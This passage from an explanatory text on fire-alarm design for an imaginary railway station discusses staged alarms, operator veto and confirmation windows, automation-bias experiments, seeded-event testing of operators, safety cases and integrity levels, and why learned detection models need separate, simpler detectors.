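Many large buildings alert people in stages rather than all at once. At British railway stations, an announcement may ask a fictitious "Inspector Sands" to go to the control room or a particular platform. This tells staff, but not passengers, that something has set off a fire alarm. The fire warning system can play the message automatically, according to Wikipedia's *Inspector Sands*. Staff then investigate before anyone decides whether to evacuate the station. Lee Coates, technical director of the company Wrightstyle, calls this a sensible precaution against unnecessary evacuation, panic and disruption. The code is no longer very secret, but most passengers probably still ignore it.

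American hospitals use staff-only alarms for a different reason. Many emergency department patients can't leave without help, so the alarm there may sound only at the nurses' station. Most passengers can walk out of the station on their own, so a staff-only signal should only ever be the first stage of an alarm for them.

The next stage alerts the area nearest the danger. In tall buildings, US codes require an alarm on at least the floor with the fire, the floor above and the floor below. This keeps the stairs clearer for the people in most danger, because the rest of the building isn't using them at the same time. At the station, the first zone should include both platform 2 and the ticket hall directly above it, because smoke rises and 600 people are about to walk through the hall.

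The stages could run like this for the smoke at 8.20. The system immediately warns the operator, pages the nearest member of staff and holds the next train. If nobody acknowledges the warning within 15 seconds, or nobody stops the countdown in the following 60, the alarm sounds on platform 2 and in the ticket hall. The rest of the station hears it a minute later unless the operator keeps it from spreading, or sooner if a detector elsewhere trips. Each stage leads to the next if people do nothing. If the alarm needed approval to spread, an absent operator could still leave half the station uninformed.

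Staging leaves the people in the last stage less time, so the designer needs a separate time budget for each zone. Testing also takes longer, since engineers have to check that every detector alerts the right zones and no others.

### Wording that admits doubt

A siren sounds the same whether the chance of fire is 20% or 95%, but a spoken message can express the difference. When Transport for London has to close an Underground station, for example because of a suspected fire, its announcement gives the reason as "a reported emergency" and tells people to leave immediately (TfL's *Emergency evacuation on the Tube*). The word "reported" avoids claiming more than staff know, while the instruction is unconditional, so passengers don't have to judge whether the report is serious enough to act on.

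The station could use the same approach for two messages, a weaker one and then a stronger one. While staff are checking, it could announce, "We are checking a report of smoke on platform 2. Please be ready to leave by the stairs at the far end." Once the countdown ends, the announcement would change to, "There may be a fire on platform 2. Leave now by the stairs at the far end." If the smoke turns out to be from a hot brake, neither message will have been false, so passengers may be more likely to believe the next one.

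The weaker message is still an action and needs its own row in the station table. Some passengers will leave as soon as they hear the word "smoke", and a few hundred people who half-expect an evacuation may crowd towards the stairs. Others may take "may be a fire" as permission to wait for their train. In Pā‘ia, even a siren and an evacuation order did not persuade everyone, so softer wording could easily make things worse. Until the station has tried the weaker message in drills, it would be safer to tell only the staff at that stage.

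### Authority that changes with the situation

The best arrangement for a staffed control room may be a poor one at 3 a.m., when the room is empty. According to Rietz, NFPA 72 allows a building to use the positive alarm sequence for only some detectors or areas, or only at set times. A theatre can use the sequence during a performance, when stage smoke may trip a detector and trained staff are watching, and return to an immediate alarm when the building is unoccupied.

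Staffing is a better reason for such changes than crowding, because an empty control room leaves nobody to check the alarm, while a rush-hour crowd may not much alter the balance between the two kinds of error. Building work is another good reason. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, reported two fire alarm incidents in three days in September 2016. One emptied a station and the other nearly did. Network Rail advised afterwards that people planning work must communicate with those in control of the site. At the imaginary station, an operator who knew that contractors were cutting concrete could have somebody beside the detector, ready to check it within the window. Inhibiting the detector instead would leave it unable to sound the alarm at all.

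The main objection to changing the system's authority is that operators lose track of who is supposed to act. Suppose the night shift has switched the system from a veto window to confirmation. The day operator, unaware of the change, sees a smoke warning and waits for the countdown to finish while a member of staff looks for the cause. But there is no countdown, and the alarm doesn't sound because the system now needs the operator to confirm it first.

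The US code addresses this kind of confusion in one case by prohibiting presignal in one part of a building when the rest has automatic alarms. Rietz, an experienced designer, explains that this mix would confuse both the occupants and the fire service, but gives no measurements of how often people get confused. Yet the same code allows the positive alarm sequence to cover only part of a building, which also mixes two arrangements. A likely reason is that both of these arrangements sound an alarm if nobody acts, so somebody who forgets which one covers an area may be wrong about when the alarm will come, but not about whether it will.

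When a system's mode changes over time, designers can have the alarm sound in every mode if the operator doesn't respond, and change only the length of the countdown. A station might allow 75 seconds by day and none at night. An operator who forgot the mode could then get an alarm, possibly a false one, sooner than expected, but would never wait for an alarm that wasn't coming. The screen should give the remaining time in words, such as "The alarm will sound in 42 seconds unless you stop it", because an operator under pressure may not remember what "mode B" means. The system shouldn't lengthen the countdown while a warning is active, and it should use the shorter countdown if it can't tell whether anyone is on duty.

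A station can avoid modes entirely by keeping the veto window in place all night. If nobody is in the control room to acknowledge the warning, the alarm sounds after 15 seconds, so nobody has to remember to change a setting.

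## Testing whether the operator's check adds safety

A veto window doesn't help if the operator looks at a real fire and stops the countdown. The calculations so far assumed that the station's operator passes 90% of real warnings and 5% of false ones, and only testing the operators can show whether those figures are right.

If the operator approves every warning, passengers hear as many false alarms as they would with an automatic alarm, and every real alarm comes later. With the earlier figures, and a false alarm counted as 1 unit of loss, the delay raises the expected loss from 0.025 to about 0.12 units a day. The check helps only if the operator approves real warnings much more often than false ones.

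### Bainbridge's argument

The classic reason for doubting the operator's check comes from *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983). The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where engineers had automated normal running and left operators to deal with anything unusual. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which are often the hardest, and loses the routine work that used to provide practice. When the automation fails, something is probably already wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less chance to practise.

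An operator at the imaginary station would get very little practice. The system gives about six warnings in 1,000 days. If five operators share the shifts, each of them sees a warning about every two years and a real emergency about every 14 years.

Watching the screens doesn't make up for this. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also need time to understand the situation. Those who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over for this reason, whereas the station's operator has 60 seconds to investigate.

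Bainbridge also points out that designers contradict themselves when they install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this checking "an impossible task", because it isn't clear why anyone should prefer the operator's judgement when the two disagree.

An operator can check an alarm without repeating the computer's analysis if they can get evidence that the computer doesn't have. At a train station, for example, somebody on the platform can phone to say that the smoke is coming from a hot brake. If the operator can see only the readings that the computer has already used, they would have to repeat its analysis to check the alarm, and approving it would count the same evidence twice.

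### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists call it complacency when people monitor or check an automated system too little because it seems to work. They call it automation bias when people let the machine's advice outweigh other information, or accept it without looking for any. The terms overlap, since an operator who approves a warning without opening the camera picture shows both.

An operator who checks poorly may follow wrong advice, such as a recommendation to evacuate when the camera clearly shows a hot brake. If there is a fire but the screen puts the probability at only 5%, an operator who trusts it may stop an alarm that should sound. A second kind of error is missing an emergency because the system gave no warning. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review that found both errors among experts as well as beginners, and found that training and instructions had not prevented them.

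Requiring approval doesn't help with emergencies the system misses, because the system requests approval only for those it has detected. Out of 1,000 real emergencies, the station's system would miss 20. An unusually alert operator might notice 10 of those on the cameras. But if the system had to wait for approval before sounding the alarm for the other 980, the same operator would wrongly dismiss 98 of them.

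If the system sounded the alarm automatically, the operator could still notice those 10 emergencies and sound a manual alarm, provided the control room had one. Catching the system's misses is therefore a good reason to have an operator, but not to make the system wait for the operator before sounding an alarm.

### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated spacecraft

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested directly whether people catch a machine's mistake. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, in which valves leaked or jammed and sensors failed. One group diagnosed and managed the faults without help. The other three groups each had an automated aid. The first aid only gave a diagnosis, the second also recommended actions, and the third worked by confirmation, carrying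 out the actions itself once the student approved.

The researchers told the students who had an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got one wrong.

| Help from the aid | Students | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 14 | 6 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 14 | 7 |
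| Diagnosis and actions, after approval | 14 | 5 |

When the aid was right, students with an aid diagnosed almost all the faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without one, and they were faster. But when the aid misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 students using it accepted its diagnosis, although nearly all the students without an aid got that fault right.

Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent about the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people looked at the evidence without taking it in. A log showing that the station's operator opened the camera picture before approving the alarm is therefore weak evidence that the operator really checked it.

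A second experiment, with 88 students, used only the aid that acted after approval. Half of the students saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had again opened all the necessary readings, but four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen.

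After the early failure, the students' trust in the aid slowly recovered over the next 15 or so correct diagnoses, but they went on checking about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure. This is encouraging for training, but the session lasted a few hours at most, and nobody knows whether the extra checking would continue through two uneventful years in a control room.

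The students also dealt with a fault every few minutes. A station operator has less practice, but might examine a rare warning more carefully than the twentieth of the day. The results therefore don't give an error rate the station can use. Even in two earlier experiments with similar tasks, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%.

The problem affects pilots as well as students. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. Pilots made more correct decisions when they had a correct aid than when they had none, but they made fewer when the aid was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A wrong aid did more harm when it recommended an action than when it only described the icing.

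In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, which used the same kind of simulation, people spent more time checking the diagnosis when the aid would act unless they vetoed it than when it only recommended actions. One possible reason is that people can save time by approving a recommendation quickly but can't shorten a fixed countdown, so they use it to check. However, the two versions also put people under different time pressure, and practice affected the results, so the experiment only mildly supports using a veto window rather than confirmation.

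### When advice moves from information to action

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the machine did more of the work, routine performance improved and people's workload generally fell, but people understood less of what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

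This is another reason to keep the diagnosis and the recommendation separate on the station's screen, but a diagnosis alone isn't necessarily safe. In the spacecraft experiment, the students who received only a diagnosis followed the wrong one about as often as the others, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. The combined experiments measured several kinds of failure, including having to take over when the automation stopped, which requires different skills from spotting a wrong diagnosis.

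Jamieson and Skraaning distrust such predictions for complex systems and prefer to develop design principles from observation. That is a reason for the station to test its own operators on its own screens.

### Control rooms with and without AI support

More recent experiments have used settings closer to a control room. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had paper procedures and an unranked list of alarms. A second group had alarms ranked by importance, a third also had the procedures on screen, and a fourth had AI support as well. The AI identified the fault, explained its likely consequences and gave a shortened list of steps.

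In the two simpler scenarios, people with AI support reacted faster and recovered the plant sooner than those with only ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, a reactor was at risk of overheating while many alarms sounded at once, and the AI made almost no measurable difference. Ranking the alarms seems to have helped more, because fewer people in the group with ranked alarms let the reactor get dangerously hot than in the group with unranked alarms. This evidence is fairly weak because the researchers made about 30 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

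A fire in a station is more like the hardest scenario, so a supplier's demonstration with one clear warning would be a poor guide to how much the system helps.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared people with and without AI support in the same kind of simulated plant. Some of the 47 participants may also have been in the larger study. Those with AI support were faster and more accurate and found the work easier, but they recovered the plant only about as well as those without it and had a lower overall performance score. Amazu and colleagues found higher scores with AI in the two simpler scenarios, so the difference may come from averaging all three scenarios.

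The AI group also had lower situational awareness, meaning a weaker grasp of what was happening and what might happen next. The paper's abstract reports that the AI increased situational awareness, but the paper's comparison of the groups shows a decrease. An assessor who read only the abstract would be misled about something an operator needs in order to catch mistakes.

The faults in these scenarios were in the plant's equipment, and Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as the best available. The experiments therefore measured whether good advice helps people, and provide little evidence about whether people would have caught bad advice. A supplier could truthfully report that operators work faster with its product without having tested whether they catch its bad advice.

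Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe the confusion that observers saw during the 92-person experiment. Several people did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion. Others followed both the AI and the ordinary procedure, thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. One person shut down the whole plant by mistake because the "close" button for a window was the same blue as the emergency shutdown button.

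In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told people to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but nobody fully complied. A rule that the operator must ignore minor alarms during a fire is also unlikely to work unless the screen hides them. At the station, the buttons for sounding and stopping the alarm should look different and be far apart.

### How people judge an AI's mistakes

A station also needs people to judge whether the system itself is good enough, and they may base that judgment on something other than how well it does its task. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three experiments with 33 members of the public in each. Participants looked at sequences of railway pictures in which an AI had supposedly marked every person, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Müller had actually placed the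 marks by hand.

In the second experiment, the average rating was 95 when every mark was correct, 79 when the AI had also marked an object as a person, and 65 when it had missed somebody. That order is reasonable because missing a person on a railway can be fatal, while a false detection may only stop a train.

But the ratings depended heavily on where the missed person was. A miss directly in front of the train scored about 38, and one far away and clear of the tracks scored about 80. Müller had told the participants that the AI could not judge danger and only had to find people, but they seem to have rated how well it would prevent accidents.

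That may be a better question for a station, but a single rating mixes how often the system makes mistakes with how much harm the rater imagines, and the station's calculation needs a separate figure for each. An assessor should therefore count misses and false warnings by comparing the system's output with answers settled beforehand, and use the agreed figures for harm.

The participants saw each original picture beside the marked one and had plenty of time to compare them. The experiments therefore measure how people judge mistakes they can see, which is much easier than noticing one during a shift. Railway staff might also rate the mistakes differently.

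### The case against token oversight

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that many organizations say a system has a "human in the loop" to make it sound safe, without explaining what the person does. They compare this with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how good their products are for the environment. They also draw on Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight assume people can provide it, and that such rules can make faulty software seem acceptable while shifting the blame when it fails.

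The strongest evidence they cite is a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the person and to improve it otherwise. If the same holds at the station, improving the fire detection could turn a useful check into a harmful one, even if the operator performed as well as before.

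However, a person and a system that together do worse than the better of the two may still do better than the person alone, and many of the tasks in this broad review have little in common with checking a fire alarm. Wilson and colleagues also report no measurements of their own. Their argument puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that human oversight adds safety, but it doesn't establish that oversight usually fails.

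The best argument for the operator's check is still that operators sometimes have information the sensors don't, such as a phone call from the platform. With it, an operator of fairly ordinary skill can correct the system's mistakes, even when the system is very good.

Wilson and colleagues suggest looking at who the people are, what they can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in has any effect. At the station, this would quickly show that some checks are token ones. For example, if no camera covers the end of platform 2 and nobody is free to go there, the operator has the authority to stop the alarm but no good basis for doing so.

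### Keeping the skill of checking

A good operator can get worse at checking through lack of practice. Gan and Gan cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Before clinics introduced AI to help find the growths, doctors found at least one in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

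Some industries set a minimum amount of practice. A licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months to stay active. Those who fall short need 40 hours under supervision before they return. Every operator also takes a practical test each year. Airline pilots in the US must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

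The rule should count the warnings an operator has examined rather than hours at the station, because an operator can spend hundreds of hours there without seeing one. Most of these warnings would have to be simulated. One simulated warning a month would give each operator about 28 times as much practice as real warnings do. Bainbridge recommends using simulators to teach general strategies, since nobody can rehearse an unforeseen fault. The operator shouldn't know in advance what the trainer has planned.

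Opinions differ somewhat on whether to plant mistakes in the machine's output. Bainbridge warns that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate will make operators distrust it. In the spacecraft experiment, one early failure did reduce trust, but it also made people check better. The two findings are compatible if the station plants mistakes only occasionally, in training sessions, and tells operators afterwards which they were. If planted mistakes became common on the live system, operators might reasonably assume a real warning was another test.

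### A test for the station's operators

The test should use the operators who will do the job, on the screens they will use. Gan and Gan recommend seeded errors, known mistakes that the tester plants among cases whose right answers are already settled. The station needs several kinds of event, because an operator can be good at one and poor at another:

| Seeded event | What the system does | Right response | Mistake it can reveal |
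|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Warns correctly | Let the alarm sound | Dismissing a real warning |
| Hot brake | Warns of a fire | Stop the alarm | Following a false warning |
| Fire with little visible smoke | Warns, but gives fire a low probability | Let the alarm sound | Accepting false reassurance |
| Fire the detectors miss | Nothing | Sound the alarm by hand | Not noticing a missing warning |
| Ordinary activity | Nothing | Do nothing | Sounding a needless alarm |

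The procedure could then go as follows:

1. Before the test, the people who run the station write down the pass mark, the time limit and what will happen if the operators fail.
2. Two people who won't take the test agree on the right response to each event. They also check that an operator could find it out from the cameras, phone and staff available.
3. The tester runs the events on a copy of the control desk that can't sound the real alarm, while another operator looks after the station. Some events come hours into a quiet shift. Others come while the phone is ringing and a passenger is asking for help.
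4. The tester records each decision and the time from the warning to the decision. No answer counts as a result too, and under confirmation an approval that comes after the 90-second limit counts as a dismissal.
5. Straight after some of the events, the tester asks what the camera and the readings showed. An operator who opened the picture but can't describe it may have approved the alarm out of habit.
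6. The tester runs the same events with the system acting alone, and some comparable ones with operators who get no advice. Without these comparisons, a good result could be due entirely to the machine, and nobody would notice advice that makes operators worse.

The pass mark can come from the earlier costs. Suppose a false alarm counts as 50 units, a miss as 1,000 and the delay in a real emergency as 100. If the operator approves a share a of real warnings and a share b of false ones, confirmation is better than an automatic alarm when:

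0.25 × (1 − b) > 0.98 − 0.882 × a

The left side is the daily harm avoided when the operator stops false alarms, and the right side is the daily harm added when the operator dismisses or delays real warnings. For the check to add safety, an operator who approves 5% of false warnings must approve at least 84% of real ones, and one who approves 20% of false warnings must approve at least 88%. If a false alarm counts as less than about 20 units, the station could skip testing confirmation, because the delay alone would do more harm than the false alarms even if the operator never made a mistake.

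With a veto window, the same mark applies to the warnings that the operator answers, because the others set off the alarm anyway.

Gan and Gan also use a standard measure of how well people can tell real cases from false ones, whatever their willingness to say yes:

d′ = z(share of real warnings approved) − z(share of false warnings approved)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The station's assumed operator, who approves 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, has a d′ of about 2.9. An operator who approves 90% of both can't tell them apart and has a d′ of 0.

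The station can use d′ to decide what to do about a disappointing result. An operator who approves 90% of real warnings and 5% of false ones has a d′ of about 2.9, and so does one who approves 97% and 15%, but the expected loss is about 0.22 units a day with the first and 0.18 with the second. The station might therefore get a better result from the same operators by telling them to let the alarm sound when in doubt. If d′ is low, the operators need better information or more practice.

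A convincing test needs many events. If operators approve 5% of false warnings and dismiss no more than 9 of 100 seeded fires, the station can be about 95% confident that they would approve warnings for at least 84% of similar fires. Operators who would approve 90% would fail this test slightly more than half the time. The strict test is still reasonable because wrongly rejecting them would raise the expected loss only from about 0.22 to 0.27 units a day, whereas accepting operators who approve just 70% would raise it to about 0.40. The tester should also check each operator's results, since one person could dismiss half of the fires even if the group's average is good.

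Even in this test, the operators will probably do better than they would on real shifts. With 100 fires and as many false warnings, each of the five operators would see about 40 events, more than they would meet in a whole career, and would soon start to expect them. The tester should report the results for each operator's first event separately, because that event is the closest to a real warning after two quiet years. Five first events are too few to prove anything, but several stations with the same system could combine their results.

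If the operators fail, the station can add a camera or change the screen and test them again with new events. It shouldn't lower the pass mark after seeing the results. Until they pass, it should use whichever arrangement has the lower expected loss based on the figures it measured, even if that means an automatic alarm. It should also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the detection software, because the operator's check may do harm with a better version even if it helped with the old one.

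## Making the safety argument and meeting the law

Test results can justify an alarm arrangement only if somebody explains why they mean that passengers will be safe enough. Engineers usually do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim is the conclusion the station wants a reviewer to accept, and the argument connects it to the evidence. A good safety case also identifies its weakest premise, so that reviewers know where to look first.

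The table outlines two safety cases for the same general alarm, which warns of smoke on platform 2.

| | Automatic alarm | Operator control |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Passengers are safer if the system sounds the alarm at once | Passengers are safer if the operator checks each warning first |
| Argument | A fast fire leaves 90 seconds for a decision, and one response in 20 takes 150 seconds or more. The system detects 98% of fires and rarely gives a false warning | Most warnings are false, and an evacuation can injure people. The operator has camera pictures and phone calls that the system doesn't use |
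| Evidence | Test fires, timed evacuations, a log of false warnings, fault tests on the sirens | Seeded events, response times, staffing records |
| Weakest premise | A needless evacuation does little harm, even in the rush hour | Somebody answers every warning in time |

The weakest premise in the case for an automatic alarm is how much harm a false alarm does. The station can't test this by experiment, because it would have to make 600 people believe there was a fire and count how many fell on the stairs. A drill is a poor substitute because the volunteers know there is no fire. Records of past false alarms at busy stations would be better evidence, though managers may not have written down minor injuries. The premise matters because, with the earlier figures, an automatic alarm is the better choice only if a false alarm does less than about 39 units of harm.

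The weakest premise in the case for waiting for the operator is easier to test than the weakest premise in the case for automatic alarms, but it is more likely to be false. If nobody answers 30% of warnings, a system that waits for confirmation misses 38% of emergencies.

Both arguments also assume that the system detects the fire, because the operator will usually learn of it from the system. Doubts about the detectors therefore weaken both arguments and give little reason to choose one over the other.

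People can also write a safety case to defend a decision they have already made. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The station could guard against this by having the supplier write the case for an automatic alarm, having the operators write the case for their own control, and asking each side to challenge the other's case.

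### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process industries such as oil refining. Both use safety integrity levels, which are graded reliability requirements for an automatic safety function. For a function needed no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed.

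| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests needed to support the upper limit | Time for that many fires at the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 | 80 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 | 820 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 8,200 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 82,000 years |

The station's system misses 2% of emergencies, which is within the band for level 1. If the operator must confirm each alarm, the share of emergencies without an alarm rises to 11.8%, too high even for level 1. If approvals that take 150 seconds or more also count as failures, the failure rate is at least 16%.

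This comparison is only a rough guide, because a safety integrity level mainly concerns whether the equipment works. For a single device that can fail without anyone noticing, engineers use an approximation:

average probability of failure = rate of hidden failures × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a hidden failure begins, on average, halfway between two tests. If a smoke detector fails silently once in 50 years and staff test it once a year, the probability is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. If they test it every three months, the probability falls to 0.0025.

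The level applies to the whole chain from detector to siren, and the failure probabilities of the parts roughly add up when they are small. If the probabilities are 0.0025 for the detector, 0.001 for the control panel and 0.01 for the sirens, the total is 0.0135, which meets level 1 but not level 2. A better detector would barely lower the total, because most of it comes from the sirens. In Lahaina, most of the sirens were probably out of order, so even perfect detection might have warned few people.

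A certificate can also mislead a buyer. A detector certified for level 2 is very likely to respond when smoke reaches it, but the certificate doesn't establish that smoke will reach it. If smoke reaches the station's detector in time in only 95% of fires, about 6% of fires will get no timely alarm from this chain, even if the electronics perform as certified.

A supplier can't earn a level just by measuring a low failure rate either. The standards also prescribe how engineers must specify, write, review and change the software, with stricter methods at higher levels. They do this because software doesn't wear out as a relay does. If a program contains a mistake, it will fail every time the same conditions occur, and a test that never creates those conditions won't find it.

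Fire alarms in buildings usually follow product standards, such as the European EN 54 series, instead of having a safety integrity level. Railways have their own safety standards, so the station may never need a formal level, but the bands are still useful for judging how ambitious a claim is.

### Credit for ordinary software and for people

IEC 61511 allows an analyst to assume that a control system that wasn't built to the standard reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most. If the station followed this rule, it would have to assume that its advisory software fails in at least one emergency in ten, even if the supplier had measured a miss rate of 2%.

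Analysts commonly allow the same factor of ten for a person who responds to an alarm, if the alarm is clear and the person has practised the response. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide to industrial alarms, advises against assuming that anyone fails less than once in 100 times, however good the conditions. Many process companies want the person to have at least ten minutes to respond, but the station's operator has 90 seconds.

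When the operator must confirm an alarm, both the software and the operator have to succeed, so the operator's failures add to the software's. A supplier therefore can't multiply a factor of ten for the software by a factor of ten for the operator to claim a factor of 100. That would be right only if either of them could raise the alarm without the other.

An automatic alarm with a separate manual button is different, because the operator can then catch fires that the software misses.

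### How many tests are enough

The number of tests in the table comes from a short calculation. Suppose the true probability of failure is p, and the system passes n independent tests without failing. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the probability of failure is below p, testers usually ask for enough tests to make this chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

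For a failure rate of 1 in 100, n is about 300, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is 0.049. For 1 in 1,000, n is about 3,000. Here, 95% confidence means that a system that failed more often than claimed would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The test allows no failures. If the system fails once, the testers need about 475 tests to support the 1-in-100 claim.

At one fire in 1,000 days, 300 real fires would take 820 years, so the station has to use artificial ones. If engineers could run five test fires a night after the last train, 300 would take 60 nights and 3,000 would take 600. A claim of 1 in 100 is expensive but possible, while 1 in 1,000 is probably impractical for a single station. Several stations could share the work if they had the same equipment and similar platforms.

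False warnings are much easier to count, because every ordinary day is a test. The station can run the system in shadow mode, where the software records when it would have sounded the alarm but can't sound it. If a false alarm counts as 50 units of harm, the limit for an automatic alarm is the 0.4% of days given earlier, and about 750 days without a false warning would support a claim that the system meets it. The station's system, which gives false warnings on 0.5% of days, would probably give three or four in that time and fail.

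After two years, the people who run the station could therefore know the false-alarm rate fairly well but still have to rely on artificial fires to estimate the miss rate. They shouldn't treat a low false-alarm rate as evidence of a low miss rate, because a detector with a dead battery gives no false alarms either.

### Why learned models need more evidence

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the emergencies the system will face. That assumption is easier to defend for a simple smoke detector than for a learned model. If the detector trips at one density of smoke, engineers have good reason to expect it to trip at higher densities, so a few tests cover many possible fires. A learned model may recognize a fire in two pictures and miss it in a third that looks almost the same to a person, so engineers can't generalize from a few tests in the same way.

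Engineers can't test every picture a camera might take, and they may not think to test the ones that matter, such as a fire behind a steamed-up window or one reflected in a wet floor. The model will still give such a picture a score, which may be wrong even when it indicates high confidence. Car makers treat this as a separate kind of failure, covered by ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard for dangers that arise when every part works as intended but the design can't cope with the situation.

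Conditions also change after the tests. New lighting, a repainted wall or a different model of train could alter thousands of pictures in the same way and suddenly make the old results unreliable. The safety case should list the conditions in which the test results apply and name somebody responsible for noticing when they change. For example, after replacing a camera, the station could limit the model to giving advice until engineers have tested it again.

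The number of tests can be misleading too. Suppose a supplier tests a model on 3,000 pictures of fires and it misses none. If the pictures show only 30 fires, 100 of each, they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests, because pictures of the same fire look alike. In the worst case they count as only 30, which would support a claim that the miss rate is below about 10%, rather than below about 0.1%.

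Each new version of the model raises the problem again. Engineers can easily run it on the old recordings, but if they have used those recordings to improve it, a perfect result may only mean that the model has learned them. The station therefore needs some recordings that the supplier has never seen.

### What the standards on AI and functional safety say

IEC 61508 gives little guidance on learned models. Its 2010 part on software advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. But its methods rely on engineers specifying what a program should do and then checking each part of the program against that specification, and nobody can write such a specification for recognising a crowd that looks dangerous.

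The international standards bodies addressed this gap in ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes by whether engineers can show it is safe using existing standards, only with additional methods, or not with any method now available. It also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that engineers have separated from the safety function so that it can't interfere. A fixed smoke threshold would need only the existing standards, but the crowd monitor would need additional methods at best.

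TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. The standards bodies then began work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that would set requirements. Under ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, car manufacturers should argue explicitly that each AI component is safe enough and keep checking that argument once the cars are on the road. Neither TR 5469 nor ISO/PAS 8800 gives a formula for converting a model's accuracy into a safety integrity level, and an assessor should be suspicious of a supplier who offers one.

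### Separating the detector that trips from the model that advises

The usual remedy is to have a simple, independent detector trip the alarm and to use the learned model only for advice. The safety case then depends mostly on equipment that engineers know how to test. If the model fails, the fire alarm still works, though the station loses some useful advice.

The separation has to be physical as well as logical. The simple detector needs its own sensor, its own power supply and its own connection to the sirens. Engineers can check this by switching off the advisory computer, blowing test smoke into the detector and listening for the alarm. If it doesn't sound, the detector and the computer aren't independent, even if the wiring diagram shows them as separate.

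The drawback is that the model can detect some dangers the simple detector can't. A camera might show a burning bag before any smoke reaches the ceiling. Suppose that, out of 100 fires, the detector catches 90 in time and the model would catch another 8. Suppose also that nobody stops the detector's alarms and that the operator, as before, leaves 30% of the model's warnings unanswered and approves 90% of the real ones among the rest.

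| What the model may do | Fires with an alarm, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| Advise the operator | 95 |
| Sound the alarm after a veto window | 97 |
| Sound the alarm at once | 98 |

If the model can only advise, the station will therefore miss about three more fires in 100. The station should weigh that loss against the false alarms the model would cause if it could act alone. The last two rows also depend on the model catching those 8 fires, which the station would find hard to prove, whereas the figure of 90 is much better established.

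The drawback is greater for a crowd crush, because no simple detector can recognize one. The station could count people through the ticket gates and stop letting them in above a fixed number, which would be easy to test but wouldn't detect 200 people pressing against one closed door in a half-empty station. To detect that, the station would have to rely on either the model or somebody who happens to be watching.

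Letting the model block the simple detector's false alarms, for example when the camera shows a hot brake, would undo the separation. The alarm would then fail whenever the model wrongly blocked it, so the station would again have to test the model hundreds or thousands of times. The safety argument is much easier to make if the model can only add alarms.

### Voting between detectors

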